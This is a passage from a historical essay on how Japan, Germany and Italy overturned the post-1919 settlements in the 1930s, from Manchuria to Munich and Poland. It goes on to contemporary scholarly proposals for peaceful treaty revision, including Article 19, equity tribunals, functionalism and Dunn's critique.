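The Lytton Commission's report, reprinted in *李顿调查团档案文献集*, a Chinese document collection, ends with a detailed plan for revision. China would keep sovereignty over the three Manchurian provinces but declare them autonomous, in an internationally binding document that set out how the parties could later revise its terms. A gendarmerie with foreign instructors would replace all other armed forces, Chinese and Japanese. Many of the foreign advisers would be Japanese. Japanese subjects would gain the right to settle and lease land throughout Manchuria, not only in the south, and China would promise to suppress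 organised boycotts. The commissioners thought these terms "at least as beneficial to Japan as the present treaties and agreements".

According to TIME's *Five Wise Westerners*, the Japanese government announced that it would leave the League if the League adopted Lytton's position. *After the Enquiry the Lytton Report* recounts that several smaller members, including Sweden and Czechoslovakia, wanted a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to persuade it to make concessions. Japan ended this attempt at persuasion on 14 February 1933 by replying that only the independence of Manchukuo could guarantee peace.

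Ten days later the Assembly adopted a report based on Lytton's. The League of Nations' *The League from Year to Year (1933)* lists the 42 states that voted for it, among them Germany, Italy and Hungary. They recommended that Japan withdraw its troops to the railway zone and that the two governments negotiate an autonomous regime with the help of a committee. They expressly did not ask for a return to the conditions of 1931. Paul Hymans, presiding again, called the recommendations "an offer of collaboration" and said they lacked the force of an arbitral award.

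Yosuke Matsuoka, the chief Japanese delegate, gave the Assembly his government's justification before the vote (Matsuoka 1933, *Japan's Case in the Sino-Japanese Dispute*). He argued that China was in chaos and had never been "fully self-governing", as the Covenant required members to be, and that its sovereignty over Manchuria had been only nominal. He asked, reasonably, whether Americans would accept international control of the Panama Canal Zone, or the British would accept it in Egypt. But he also said that Manchuria was a matter on which "no concession or compromise is possible". If his government meant this, no procedure for peaceful change could have satisfied it.

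TIME's *Crushing Verdict* describes how the Lithuanian foreign minister reminded the delegates that a Polish general had seized Vilna from his country in 1920 and that the League had let the matter drop. After the vote the Japanese delegation walked out, and on 27 March Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. In the version printed in the press report *Unanimous*, Japan's foreign minister, Uchida, complained that the majority cared more about "inapplicable formulae" than about assuring peace. "Inapplicable" is the key word of Article 19, and Uchida was using it, perhaps by accident, to describe the Covenant itself.

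The League imposed no sanctions. An advisory committee told governments how to avoid recognising Manchukuo, including how to handle its stamps, currency and passports. When Japan's notice of withdrawal took effect in March 1935, the Secretary-General said that Japan no longer had "any right or obligation as regards the League", according to the American consul's report (Gilbert, *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*). The Chinese delegate protested. The Covenant let a member leave only if it had fulfilled its international obligations (TIME, *Buzz-Buzz*). Nobody acted on the protest, and Japan kept the former German Pacific islands that it held under a League mandate.

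### Japan and the naval limits

Japan left the limits on its navy lawfully. Five powers had agreed on them at Washington in February 1922. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of replacement capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the United States, the British Empire and Japan was 5:5:3. The Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Britain and the United States also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

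The Washington treaty had a much better revision clause than the Covenant. If any party thought that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security, the others had to meet it in conference to reconsider the terms. That party did not have to win a vote or prove its case first. The treaty also provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Any amendment still required every party's agreement. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any of the five parties could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice.

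Hirosi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, delivered the notice on 29 December 1934. The notice, printed in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Saito gave the reasons in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. According to the press report *Naval Treaty Denounced*, Saito also said that Japan would scrap half its navy if the three largest naval powers accepted a common maximum.

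The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's claim to be serving disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy", since the conference due under the treaty could have agreed on lower limits. Norman Davis, the American negotiator, advised Washington in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* not to punish Japan "for doing something she has a legal right to do". He thought Japan had acted illegally in Manchuria, where it had violated the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922 on China's integrity, but not in giving notice to end the naval treaty.

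The parties met in London in December 1935, and Japan proposed the same upper limit for every navy. Davis set out the American objection in a telegram. Countries differ in their distance from rivals, their coastlines and their overseas commitments, so equal fleets would not give them equal security. Japan was far from the other naval powers, so an equal fleet would have made it far stronger than its defence required and, in practice, given it control of the western Pacific. Japan withdrew from the conference on 15 January 1936 and blamed the others' "adamant opposition" to equality, according to *Japan Withdraws*.

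The American argument about geography was sound, but it implied that Japan would have to accept a smaller fleet permanently. The revision clause guaranteed Japan a hearing, but Japan wanted parity. Even parity would probably not have been enough. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and in 1937 Japanese shipyards began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

### Germany leaves Geneva and rearms

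Germany's complaint about armaments was stronger in principle. The Allies had described German disarmament as the first step towards general disarmament, but general disarmament had not followed. In March 1933 Ramsay MacDonald presented a complete draft convention to the Disarmament Conference. It would have allowed Germany 200,000 men, twice the Versailles limit, and France the same number for its home army.

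By October Britain, France and the United States wanted to spread the change in armaments over eight years. According to the League of Nations, Sir John Simon explained on 14 October that the first four years would be spent converting the continental armies to short service and setting up supervision, with no immediate rearmament. Germany would have had to wait for real equality while its neighbours inspected it. The German delegation asked for substantial disarmament by the heavily armed powers and for immediate equality. Germany left the conference the same day and gave notice of its withdrawal from the League on 19 October.

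The German foreign minister said that the conference would not achieve general disarmament and blamed the highly armed states. The State Department notes that the conference's president rejected these reasons because the programme under study provided for the equality that Germany demanded. He was right about the programme, but Germany had reason to doubt that its last four years would ever come. Hitler had already told his generals in February that he meant to rebuild the army and would perhaps use it to conquer living space in the east.

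France rejected another chance to limit the German army. In the winter of 1933–34 Hitler said that he would accept an army of 300,000 men, and Britain wanted to negotiate. The French government replied on 17 April 1934 that it would not legalise German rearmament. Hitler might have broken an agreement, but it would have given the other powers a definite limit to enforce.

On 16 March 1935 Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. It argued that the other powers had broken the disarmament bargain first, so the limits no longer bound it. A month later the League Council condemned the breach by 13 votes to none, with Denmark abstaining, and appointed a committee to consider penalties for future treaty-breakers, according to *Germany Is Rebuked by League Vote*. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) observed that the neutral members were reluctant to join what they saw as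 a quarrel between Germany and its former enemies. The American dispatch *The Ambassador in Germany (Dodd) to the Secretary of State* summarises the note in which Germany replied that governments had no right to set themselves up as its judges. Two months later Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany.

### Italy in Ethiopia

Britain and France had promised Italy colonial compensation in 1915, and Italy, one of the winners of 1919, complained that they had given it almost none of the German colonies. Mussolini also wanted to avenge Italy's defeat by the Ethiopians at Adowa in 1896. Neither grievance gave Italy a claim against Ethiopia, which had been a League member since 1923 and had taken no part in the peace settlement.

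A clash at the wells of Walwal in December 1934 gave Mussolini a pretext for invading Ethiopia. A 1928 treaty of friendship between the two countries provided for arbitration, and arbitrators examined the incident. In September 1935 a League committee proposed foreign advisers for Ethiopia and recognition of Italy's special economic interest there. Mussolini rejected the proposal. His government argued that Ethiopia tolerated slavery, could not control its territory and did not deserve to belong to the League, although Italy had supported Ethiopia's admission.

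Italian troops invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Four days later the members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12 of the Covenant. About fifty states agreed to apply sanctions, while Austria, Hungary and Albania declined. From November the participating governments banned arms sales and loans to Italy and stopped buying Italian goods. They did not cut off oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

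In December 1935 Sir Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, the British and French foreign ministers, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini parts of northern and eastern Ethiopia outright and economic control over much of the south. A French newspaper published the plan, the British public was furious and Hoare resigned. Mussolini had been considering the terms and might have accepted them. His army soon began to win, and it took Addis Ababa in May 1936. League members ended the sanctions on 15 July. Italy gave notice of withdrawal from the League in December 1937, after the League had stopped opposing Italy.

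### The Rhineland and Austria

Hitler used the quarrel over Ethiopia to send troops into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936. Germany had accepted the demilitarised zone again at Locarno in 1925, and in May 1935 Hitler had publicly promised to respect treaties that Germany had signed freely. He therefore could not call the move a protest against a dictated peace, and argued instead that France had broken Locarno by making an alliance with the Soviet Union.

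That was a legal question, and France offered to submit it to the Permanent Court at The Hague. The Nelson Evening Mail's *League Council* (1936) reported that, after the troops moved in, the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour indicated that France would treat German acceptance of the Hague proposals as a return to legality and stop demanding a withdrawal. Germany could thus have kept its soldiers in the Rhineland in exchange for arguing its case before judges, but it declined. The Council, meeting in London, found that Germany had broken the treaties but took no further action. Only about three battalions had crossed the Rhine, and many people in Britain saw no reason to fight Germans for entering their own territory.

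The peace treaties allowed Austria to unite with Germany if the League Council consented, but France and Italy could each veto this. In March 1931 Germany and Austria had proposed a more limited step, a customs union. After France put financial pressure on Austria, the two governments dropped the plan. Two days later the Permanent Court held by 8 votes to 7 that the plan was incompatible with Austria's obligations.

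In March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a plebiscite on independence. Hitler forced him to cancel it and resign, sent in the army on 12 March and annexed the country the next day. He then held his own plebiscite, in which the official result was more than 99 per cent in favour. He claimed to be carrying out the self-determination that the Allies had denied Austrians in 1919. Many Austrians welcomed the union, but because the vote took place under occupation, its result does not show how many.

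Mexico protested formally to the League, which did nothing to restore Austria. Germany told the Secretary-General that Austria had ceased to be a member. According to the State Department, the Assembly decided that this message was not a notice of withdrawal, but it claimed no contributions from Austria for the period after the message.

### Munich

About three million German speakers lived in the Sudetenland, the borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The region had belonged to Austria before 1918 and never to the German Empire, so Germany was not asking for lost territory. The peacemakers had put these German speakers in the new state without asking them, and by 1938 most voted for Konrad Henlein's Sudeten German Party. Hitler told Henlein in March to keep making demands that Prague could not accept. In early September President Benes gave way on almost all of them, but Henlein's negotiators found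 an excuse to break off the talks.

Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia by 1 October 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany to offer him the Sudetenland. Britain and France then told the Czechoslovak president, Edvard Benes, that if he refused to cede it, his country would face Germany without their help. On 30 September the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France signed an agreement at Munich that required Czechoslovakia to begin handing over the land the next day, while two Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel for the result. Czechoslovakia lost about three and a half million people, perhaps a fifth of them Czechs, and Poland took advantage of the crisis to seize Teschen.

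The Munich agreement fits the idea of peaceful change better than its reputation suggests, and E. H. Carr, a British scholar of international relations, saw it as peaceful change at the time. The four powers moved a frontier without a war, on the principle of self-determination, and the losing government accepted the terms. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), provocatively called it "a triumph for all that was best and most enlightened in British life". The method resembled Lord Robert Cecil's draft of 1919, which would have withdrawn the League's guarantee from a state that refused a recommended border change.

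Lord Robert Cecil had wanted the League to recommend treaty changes. At Munich in 1938, Germany, which claimed the Sudetenland, and its ally Italy were two of the four powers that decided the matter. Czechoslovakia, which held the land, was absent, and the deadline was the date Germany had set for invading. The agreement provided for plebiscites in disputed districts, but the commission responsible for them never held any. Britain and France promised to guarantee the new frontier, though they had just shown that they would not fight for a more defensible one. A fair tribunal would probably have upheld part of Hitler's case, but the four powers revised the frontier under threat of war, and Prague's acceptance does not amount to consent. Britain stated in 1942 that Munich no longer bound it, and West Germany recognised the agreement as void in 1973.

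The Assembly was in session in Geneva during the crisis but played no real part in it. On the day the four leaders signed their agreement, the Assembly opened for signature a protocol that would have removed the references to the peace treaties from the Covenant. Germany had long complained about the link between the Covenant and the treaties, but it had left the League five years earlier.

### The Vienna Awards, Prague and Poland

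The Munich powers had left Hungary to negotiate with Czechoslovakia over the Hungarian minority. The talks failed in October, and both governments asked Germany and Italy to arbitrate. On 2 November 1938, in Vienna, the German and Italian foreign ministers gave Hungary a strip of southern Slovakia and Ruthenia, with about a million people, most of them Hungarian. Formally, this was far more regular than Munich, since both parties had agreed in advance to accept the result. The new border was also close to the ethnic frontier that some critics of Trianon had proposed for years.

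The second award was harder to defend. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union took Bessarabia from Romania, and Hungary prepared to attack from the west. Hitler needed Romanian oil and did not want a war there. On 30 August Germany and Italy gave Hungary the northern part of Transylvania, with about two and a half million people. Hungarians made up 38 per cent of its population in Romania's 1930 census and 52 per cent in Hungary's 1941 census. The Romanian foreign minister fainted when he saw the map. The League did nothing about either award, and Hungary had given notice of withdrawal in 1939.

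Hungary thus recovered much of its lost territory without fighting a major war, but became dependent on Germany. It joined the Axis in November 1940 and took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia the following April. The peace treaty of 1947 cancelled both Vienna Awards.

Germany, meanwhile, no longer limited its claims to mainly German areas. On 15 March 1939 its army occupied Prague, and Germany made Bohemia and Moravia, home to about seven million Czechs, a protectorate. Hitler had threatened to bomb the city, but he presented the occupation as a response to the Czech president's request for protection. A week later he took Memel from Lithuania.

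Hitler's demands on Poland looked moderate. He wanted Danzig and a German road and railway across the Corridor, less than Stresemann had hoped for. Poland refused, and Britain guaranteed its independence on 31 March. On 23 May Hitler told his commanders that Danzig was not the real issue and that Germany needed living space in the east. At the end of August his government drew up a reasonable-sounding plan for a plebiscite in the Corridor, but gave Poland no real chance to consider it. Hitler's interpreter later recalled him saying that he had needed an alibi. Germany invaded on 1 September. The Assembly next met in December to discuss the Soviet attack on Finland.

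### What revision could have given them

These governments mostly did not accept serious offers when they received them, which suggests that the lack of a working procedure did not cause their turn to force.

| Case | What the government said it wanted | What others offered or the treaties allowed | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1931–33 | Respect for its treaty rights | Wider rights under Chinese sovereignty | The whole region, as a client state |
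| Naval limits, 1934–36 | Parity | A conference on request | Freedom from limits |
| German arms, 1933–35 | Equality | Equality in stages over eight years | 36 divisions |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Colonial compensation | Part of the country and economic control of more | The whole country |
| Rhineland, 1936 | Relief from a treaty it called broken | A ruling from the Permanent Court | Remilitarisation |
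| Sudetenland, 1938–39 | Self-determination for Germans | Autonomy, then cession | The Sudetenland, then the Czech lands |

The offers had defects. The Lytton plan came only after Japan had occupied Manchuria, and China might not have been able to carry it out. Hoare and Laval withdrew theirs within days. Under Simon's timetable, Germany would have had to trust states that had already disappointed it. These defects might explain why a government would go on bargaining, but not why Japan, Italy and Germany took so much more than they had asked for.

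Akira Iriye makes the best case for the opposite view of East Asia in *After Imperialism* (1965). He argued that the Washington powers broke up the old diplomacy of imperialism in China without building a workable replacement, so each dealt separately with Chinese nationalism. On this account, a joint procedure for revising the unequal treaties in the 1920s might have protected some Japanese interests and weakened the officers who wanted to act alone. This is plausible, though the officers of 1931 were trying to pre-empt a negotiated settlement as much as to make up for the lack of one.

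### Whether Hitler wanted revision

Taylor's book is still the strongest statement of the view that the war grew out of an unresolved settlement. He argued that Hitler, like earlier German statesmen, wanted to free Germany from the treaty and make it the strongest power in Europe, and that he improvised as other governments gave him openings. If Taylor was right, an orderly way of meeting German claims might have prevented the war.

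Hugh Trevor-Roper, Taylor's most severe critic, replied that Hitler had published his aims and then pursued them. In *Mein Kampf* Hitler called the demand for the frontiers of 1914 a political absurdity because they had never contained enough land, and wanted land in Russia instead. Gerhard Weinberg reached a similar conclusion from the diplomatic archives in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany* (1970 and 1980). He argued that Hitler despised politicians who wanted only the old borders, used the language of revision because foreigners found it reasonable, and regarded Munich as a setback because it had denied him a war.

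Trevor-Roper and Weinberg make the stronger case. Taylor was right that Hitler had no timetable and took opportunities as they arose, but that concerns his methods more than his aims. The occupation of Prague is hard to explain as treaty revision, and the attempt to conquer Russia cannot be explained that way at all. Hitler could have gained Danzig, or even the Corridor, through an effective Article 19, but he would still have wanted Ukraine.

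### Whether concessions to Weimar Germany would have mattered

A better procedure for revising the treaties might have kept Hitler out of office. Patrick Cohrs, in *The Unfinished Peace after World War I* (2006), argues that the agreements of 1924 and 1925 had begun to create a real peace between Germany and the western powers, but that the depression destroyed it before the eastern questions were settled. Sally Marks, in *The Illusion of Peace* (1976), was much more sceptical. She thought that most Germans had never accepted that they had lost the war, so concessions led to further demands.

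The Austrian customs union is the most useful test, because it was the one large political request by a Weimar government that others could have granted without giving up much. It would have moved no frontier, and both governments wanted it. Agreement in 1931 would have given Brüning a success in the east when he badly needed one, though it would have alarmed Czechoslovakia and would not have reduced unemployment. The most likely benefit would have come later. As Ian Kershaw shows in *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987), Hitler's bloodless successes in foreign policy made him popular far beyond his own party. He could not have won that popularity by ending restrictions that an earlier chancellor had already negotiated away.

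Even so, Margaret MacMillan was surely right to insist in *Peacemakers* (2001) that the decisions of the following twenty years, and not the terms of 1919 alone, brought on the war of 1939. In *The Interwar Otherwise* (2026), Jean d'Aspremont argues that lawyers writing this history tend to present the League's flawed design as the cause of its collapse and then as the lesson that produced the United Nations. Article 19 fits that account neatly, which is a reason to check that account against states that had the same useless clause but behaved differently.

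### The dissatisfied states that did not fight

Most dissatisfied states did not go to war over their grievances. Lithuania refused diplomatic relations with Poland over Vilna until 1938 but never attacked. Austria wanted union with Germany but obeyed the prohibition on it. China fought only after Japan invaded it. Bolivia never attacked Chile, although it fought Paraguay over the Chaco from 1932 to 1935.

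Bulgaria lost its Aegean coast in 1919 and waited twenty years to regain any territory. In September 1940 it recovered southern Dobruja from Romania through a treaty backed by German pressure. In 1941, after Germany had defeated Greece and Yugoslavia, Bulgaria joined it in occupying parts of both countries. Bulgaria kept southern Dobruja under the 1947 peace treaty.

Force failed in Peru's case. In September 1932 armed Peruvians seized Leticia, an Amazon port that Peru had ceded to Colombia in a 1922 treaty. The Peruvian government made a typical revisionist argument, that the treaty had ignored the inhabitants' wishes. It rejected the Council's report in March 1933 but accepted a settlement in May, after an assassin killed its president and a more conciliatory successor took over. According to the League of Nations, a League commission took charge of Leticia on Colombia's behalf in June,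 and the Peruvian troops left the same day. The United States and Brazil supported the arrangement, and Peru had no powerful ally to help it resist.

All these states lacked a working procedure for revision. The ones that used force successfully were strong, or had a strong patron, and expected little resistance. Hungary is the clearest example. It kept the peace for eighteen years after Trianon, then began to recover land within weeks of Munich. Italy and Japan had won the First World War, so a fairer peace for the losers would not have changed their ambitions.

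The lack of a procedure for revising treaties had more effect on the governments that should have resisted than on those that wanted revision. Because no impartial body had ever examined the German claims, some of which had merit, people in Britain could believe that Hitler was only correcting old injustices. Chamberlain's advisers doubted that Britain or the Dominions would fight to keep Germans out of Germany. British policy changed within three weeks of the occupation of Prague, when Hitler took control of the Czechs, who could not be described as German. A tribunal ruling on the Sudetenland in the 1920s might have deprived Hitler of the excuse that he was correcting an injustice, but it might also have given Germany the land where the Czechs later built their fortifications.

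## The 1930s debate on procedures for peaceful change

In the 1930s, lawyers and scholars proposed many procedures for peaceful change, including a tribunal to judge German claims. In *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations*, Kristensen (2019) distinguishes legal, political and "communitarian" mechanisms, the last of which relied on closer ties between societies. He argues that the debate was more complex than the version later scholars took from E. H. Carr, its best-known participant.

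The debate also broadened during the decade. American lawyers in the 1920s had mostly discussed the revision of particular treaties. By 1935 Philip Jessup of Columbia University was calling treaty revision "merely one of the very small aspects" of peaceful change (Imlay 2024, *Hans Morgenthau, Peaceful Change, and the Origins of American Realism*). Jessup and his colleagues now wanted to know how a whole international order could change without war. This question was more interesting but probably less useful, because nobody was in a position to renegotiate the international order as governments had renegotiated reparations and the Straits.

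### Advice, tribunals and legislation

Kunz, in *The Law of Nations, Static and Dynamic* (1933), gave the clearest account of the problem as lawyers saw it. A static legal order has no rules for changing itself, so change comes by breaking the law, through revolution within a state and war between states, whereas a dynamic order includes a lawful way to alter its rules. Kunz compared the control of war with the control of feuds in medieval Germany. In 1235 an imperial law required people with a grievance to go to court before starting a feud, but still allowed the feud if the court gave them no remedy. The Empire banned feuds completely only in 1495, by which time, in Kunz's account, it could guarantee that courts would decide disputes and enforce the result. German knights went on feuding for decades after the ban, but the comparison still helps explain the weakness of the Kellogg-Briand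 Pact, in which governments renounced war before they had built anything to replace it. When Hungary joined the pact, it said it assumed that the signatories would look for peaceful ways to remedy injustices.

The most modest proposal was to make Article 19 work. Sir John Fischer Williams, a former British legal adviser on reparations, warned in 1932 that a completely rigid framework was "bound in the end to collapse and to collapse violently". The British League of Nations Union had already called Article 19 the germ of the League's legislative power. Reformers wanted commissions of inquiry, and some, as Wright had reported, wanted to deny interested states a vote. Defenders of the settlement objected to the whole idea. Kunz quotes a French delegate who told the Assembly that "the treaties are our law", and a Polish delegate who said that seeking justice in spite of the law was revolution.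 Kunz replied that states avoid revolution at home by changing their laws in time.

That was a good answer to the Polish delegate, but it did not make the Assembly's advice any stronger. At best, reformers could argue that a government that rejected a careful report would find it harder to get help from its friends. Such a rejection might have swayed Britain, but France had already shown that it would stand by its eastern allies.

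Some lawyers therefore wanted a tribunal that could alter treaty rights. The Permanent Court's statute already let it decide a case *ex aequo et bono*, on grounds of fairness rather than law, if both parties agreed, but no parties ever did. Karl Strupp, a German jurist whom the Nazis had driven from his post in Frankfurt, had written a book on judges' power to decide in equity, and he returned to the subject in *Legal Machinery for Peaceful Change* (1937). Lord Davies, a Welsh industrialist and former Liberal MP, went further and campaigned for an equity tribunal backed by an international police force. According to *David Davies and the problem of peaceful change* (2024), he saw the force as a way to combine peaceful change with collective security, two aims that later theorists have mostly treated separately.

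Davies's plan dealt with the difficulty the French kept raising. The police force would still have protected the remaining territory of a state that lost land under an award, and it would have fought any claimant that attacked before the tribunal ruled. But governments had to agree to the tribunal first, and those with the most to lose would not accept even the existing court without conditions. When Greece accepted the Permanent Court's compulsory jurisdiction, it excluded disputes about its territorial status. Romania excluded anything that might lead "directly or indirectly" to a discussion of its territorial integrity. Kunz notes that some states also refused to make unanimous reports of the League Council binding, because the Council could then have revised a treaty without their consent.

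The judges would also have had no agreed standard of fairness. In the Corridor they would have had to weigh the wishes of the inhabitants against Poland's access to the sea and Germany's link with East Prussia, and judges are not trained to do that. The police force was even less likely. The governments that would not stop oil shipments to Italy for Ethiopia's sake were very unlikely to put their soldiers under an international commander.

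In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), Hersch Lauterpacht, a Galician-born jurist who taught in London and then Cambridge, called the balance between change and stability a central problem of legal philosophy, but advised readers not to put peaceful change in the foreground. Imlay says that Lauterpacht "effectively sidestepped the problem". By 1937 he was facing it directly. His strict standard, that states must have a duty to accept change, called for something like an international legislature, with power to bind states that voted against its decisions.

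The objection is that a legislature needs a government behind it. Frederick Schuman, an American political scientist, accepted this and proposed a federation that would begin with the United States and the British Commonwealth. He admitted in 1941 that anything so sensible did not have "a ghost of a chance" until it was too late. Lauterpacht's standard was still useful, because it would have stopped governments from presenting a weak procedure as a strong one, as the Allies had done to the Germans in June 1919.

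### Making frontiers matter less

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in Britain and the United States, doubted that moving frontiers would solve much, because each move created a new minority and a new grievance. He wanted to make frontiers matter less. If a joint authority ran the railways, ports and power stations on both sides of a border, people would have less reason to care where the border was. He developed this "functional" approach most fully in *A Working Peace System* (1943). One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which managed a river across several American states without changing their boundaries.

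Germany and Poland had already tried part of the idea in Upper Silesia. After the League divided this industrial region between them, the two governments signed a convention in 1922 that kept it working as an economic unit for fifteen years. A mixed commission and an arbitral tribunal handled complaints from many inhabitants. The arrangement did a good deal for residents, but it did not reconcile German governments to the border, which Stresemann still wanted to correct in 1925.

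The main weakness of the functional approach is that it deals with the hardships a frontier causes, while many revisionists cared more about who ruled the territory. Mitrany could reply that such attitudes change slowly and that cooperation on railways need not wait for agreement about sovereignty. Both points are fair, but they are reasons to start early, and by the time he was making the argument to League supporters in the mid-1930s, Germany was preparing to make itself independent of foreign supplies.

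John Foster Dulles, a New York lawyer and later Secretary of State, proposed a similar remedy from a different starting point. He had worked on the reparation clauses in 1919. His *War, Peace and Change* (1939) argued that people had confused peace with the status quo, and that a society in which only force can bring change will always produce leaders who believe in force. Inside a state, the law leaves ambitious people other outlets and adapts as their demands change. Nothing comparable existed between states, and Dulles did not expect a world government to provide it. He proposed lowering the barriers to the movement of goods, money and people between countries, so that governments would have less to gain from conquest. He also wanted treaties to be reconsidered regularly, which he thought the League had neglected.

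Dulles explained well why prohibitions on war do not last by themselves, but he was much less convincing about the governments of 1939. He tended to treat Germany, Italy and Japan as "dynamic" societies under pressure, as if any energetic people would have behaved the same way under it. In March 1939 he told a New York audience that only hysteria could make Americans think the three countries planned to attack them. Open trade might have weakened support for such governments if it had come before the depression, but it had little to offer a ruler who wanted the land itself.

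### Colonies and the Paris conference of 1937

Germany, Italy and Japan called themselves "have-nots" and said they needed colonies for raw materials, markets and surplus population. The smallest concession would have been an "open door" giving all foreigners equal terms of trade in every colony. But during the depression Britain and France had favoured trade within their own empires. In September 1935 Sir Samuel Hoare told the Assembly that Britain would support an inquiry into access to colonial raw materials. The League committee that followed found that colonies produced only about 3 per cent of the world's commercially important raw materials. Germany could buy most of what it wanted from independent countries, but it was short of the foreign currency to pay for it.

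These claims took up most of the decade's largest meeting on peaceful change, which the International Studies Conference held in Paris over a week in the summer of 1937. The Conference was a non-governmental body of research institutes from different countries, loosely linked to the League. About 150 people from some 20 countries attended. *The International Studies Conference, peaceful change, and the transformation of international studies* (Imlay, 2025) shows how much the Americans had invested in the meeting. James Shotwell, the Columbia historian who led their committee, hoped that a practical method of peaceful change would make the League more acceptable in the United States. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the preparations.

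*Subject matters* (Kristensen, 2022) reviews the proceedings, which included three meetings on colonies, three on raw materials and two on population. The opening speaker, a former French minister of colonies, urged colonial governments to protect their territories against nationalism. The Italian delegate Vito Catastini described colonies as a "light lunch", a partial remedy that would still help the Italian economy. Shunzo Yoshizaka of Japan presented Manchukuo as an outlet for emigrants. The Lytton Commission had reported on how Japan acquired it five years earlier. Yoshizaka's colleague Saburo Yamada wanted a "fair redistribution" of colonies. Fritz Berber, a German lawyer, said that his country's claim was a matter of right and had nothing to do with economic need.

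Delegates from the colonial powers answered that the economic case was weak and that a transfer might only lead to more demands. Some added that they had moral duties to the inhabitants, whom nobody should trade "like cattle". Berber replied that the Allies had taken the same people from Germany in exactly that way. He had a point about 1919, but it did not justify another transfer. One French argument was that only colonising nations should decide such questions, because the others had made no sacrifices and should not share the benefits. E. H. Carr, who attended, later remarked that such moral arguments often suited the states that already had what they wanted.

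The inhabitants of the colonies had the most at stake but almost no voice in the debate. Kristensen observes that even delegates who rejected the have-nots' figures usually assumed that a real shortage of land or materials would have justified a transfer. The organisers' definition of the problem encouraged this assumption. One participant said that overpopulation concerned the conference only if it endangered the peace of the world, which in practice meant that it mattered in Europe and Japan. Article 19's clause on dangerous conditions had the same bias. Some participants objected that colonial subjects were the ones who really needed peaceful change, and that justice meant giving colonies to the people who lived in them. A last-minute amendment added the "gradual disappearance of colonial status" to the conference's list of possible solutions.

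Maurice Bourquin, the Belgian jurist who summed up the proceedings, could offer little more than "Stability on the one hand, movement on the other". The American delegates went home disappointed, and Imlay quotes the complaints that the Rockefeller Foundation collected from them that autumn. Charles Leith, a geologist, disliked the emphasis on protocol. Vera Micheles Dean of the Foreign Policy Association thought that too many delegates had repeated their governments' official views. Dulles, who had chaired the study sessions, doubted that the results justified the cost.

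The complaints were partly fair. The Germans and Italians could hardly speak freely, and a week of formal sessions was poorly suited to exploring ideas. But the Americans were less detached than they believed. Their committee criticised other countries' papers and found that its own left "little to be desired". A plan that ignored what governments were saying would also have been useless after the Paris meeting, even though it would have been easy to agree on there.

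The foundation stopped funding the other national committees and told the American one to concentrate on research at home. Late in 1937 the conference's executive chose a new subject, economic policy and world peace. Shotwell resigned as chairman of the American committee in protest, because he thought nobody had yet studied peaceful change properly.

### Dunn's case against procedures

The most influential paper from the American preparations was *Peaceful Change* (1937) by Frederick Dunn, a Yale professor trained in international law. He argued that the search for better procedures was a mistake. As Imlay describes it, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

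1. No authority protects states from one another, so each relies on "self-help", meaning its own strength, to keep what it has or get what it wants.
2. A government in this position must judge any proposed change first by its effect on relative power, however just the change may be.
3. A change large enough to satisfy a revisionist state will usually weaken the state that has to make the concession.
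4. That state will therefore refuse, and a voluntary procedure cannot overrule it.
5. A compulsory procedure would need a world government with its own legislature, courts and police, which is out of reach. The League had not brought about peaceful change, and there was little reason to expect more of a successor.

Dunn concluded that new procedures treated the symptoms rather than the causes. He argued that they would work only if nations were more rational or less nationalistic, and in that case "the procedures would not be necessary".

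Dunn's argument fits the Polish Corridor very well, but its third step is weak. Many changes that mattered to revisionist states, such as the end of reparations and China's control of its tariff, barely affected the other side's security. At Montreux, Britain and France arguably became safer by letting Turkey fortify the Straits. The argument therefore applies mainly to frontiers and armaments.

The fourth step also leaves out the consequences of refusing a concession, which may be a war or the loss of an ally. A government that weighs these consequences may accept a weaker position without being irrational or generous. Dunn could answer that this is coercion and that he was writing about voluntary change. In practice the two are hard to separate, since some pressure lay behind most of the agreed revisions of the period.

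His closing remark is clever but overstated. Reasonable governments still need procedures to establish facts, find terms both sides can accept and share the blame at home. The Dawes committee did all of this for reparations in 1924, although neither France nor Germany had become noticeably less nationalistic.

### Borchard and Wright

Two American lawyers disagreed about whether change or security had to come first. Edwin Borchard of Yale thought that law governed only minor matters between states and that power decided the rest. Because the balance of power kept shifting, he thought that trying to preserve a settlement would provoke the rising powers it shut out. He regarded the League as a disguised alliance of the winners and called the "enforcement of peace" a contradiction in terms. He expected sanctions to turn local wars into general ones.

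Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago, whose reading of Article 19 was among the more generous, supported both the League and sanctions. In 1932 he told a correspondent that sanctions needed to be accompanied by "adequate machinery to change the status quo". As Germany, Italy and Japan became more aggressive, he gave priority to restraining them, and in 1938 he wrote that collective security was a prerequisite for peaceful change. He also insisted that any change be collective and have the consent of everyone concerned.

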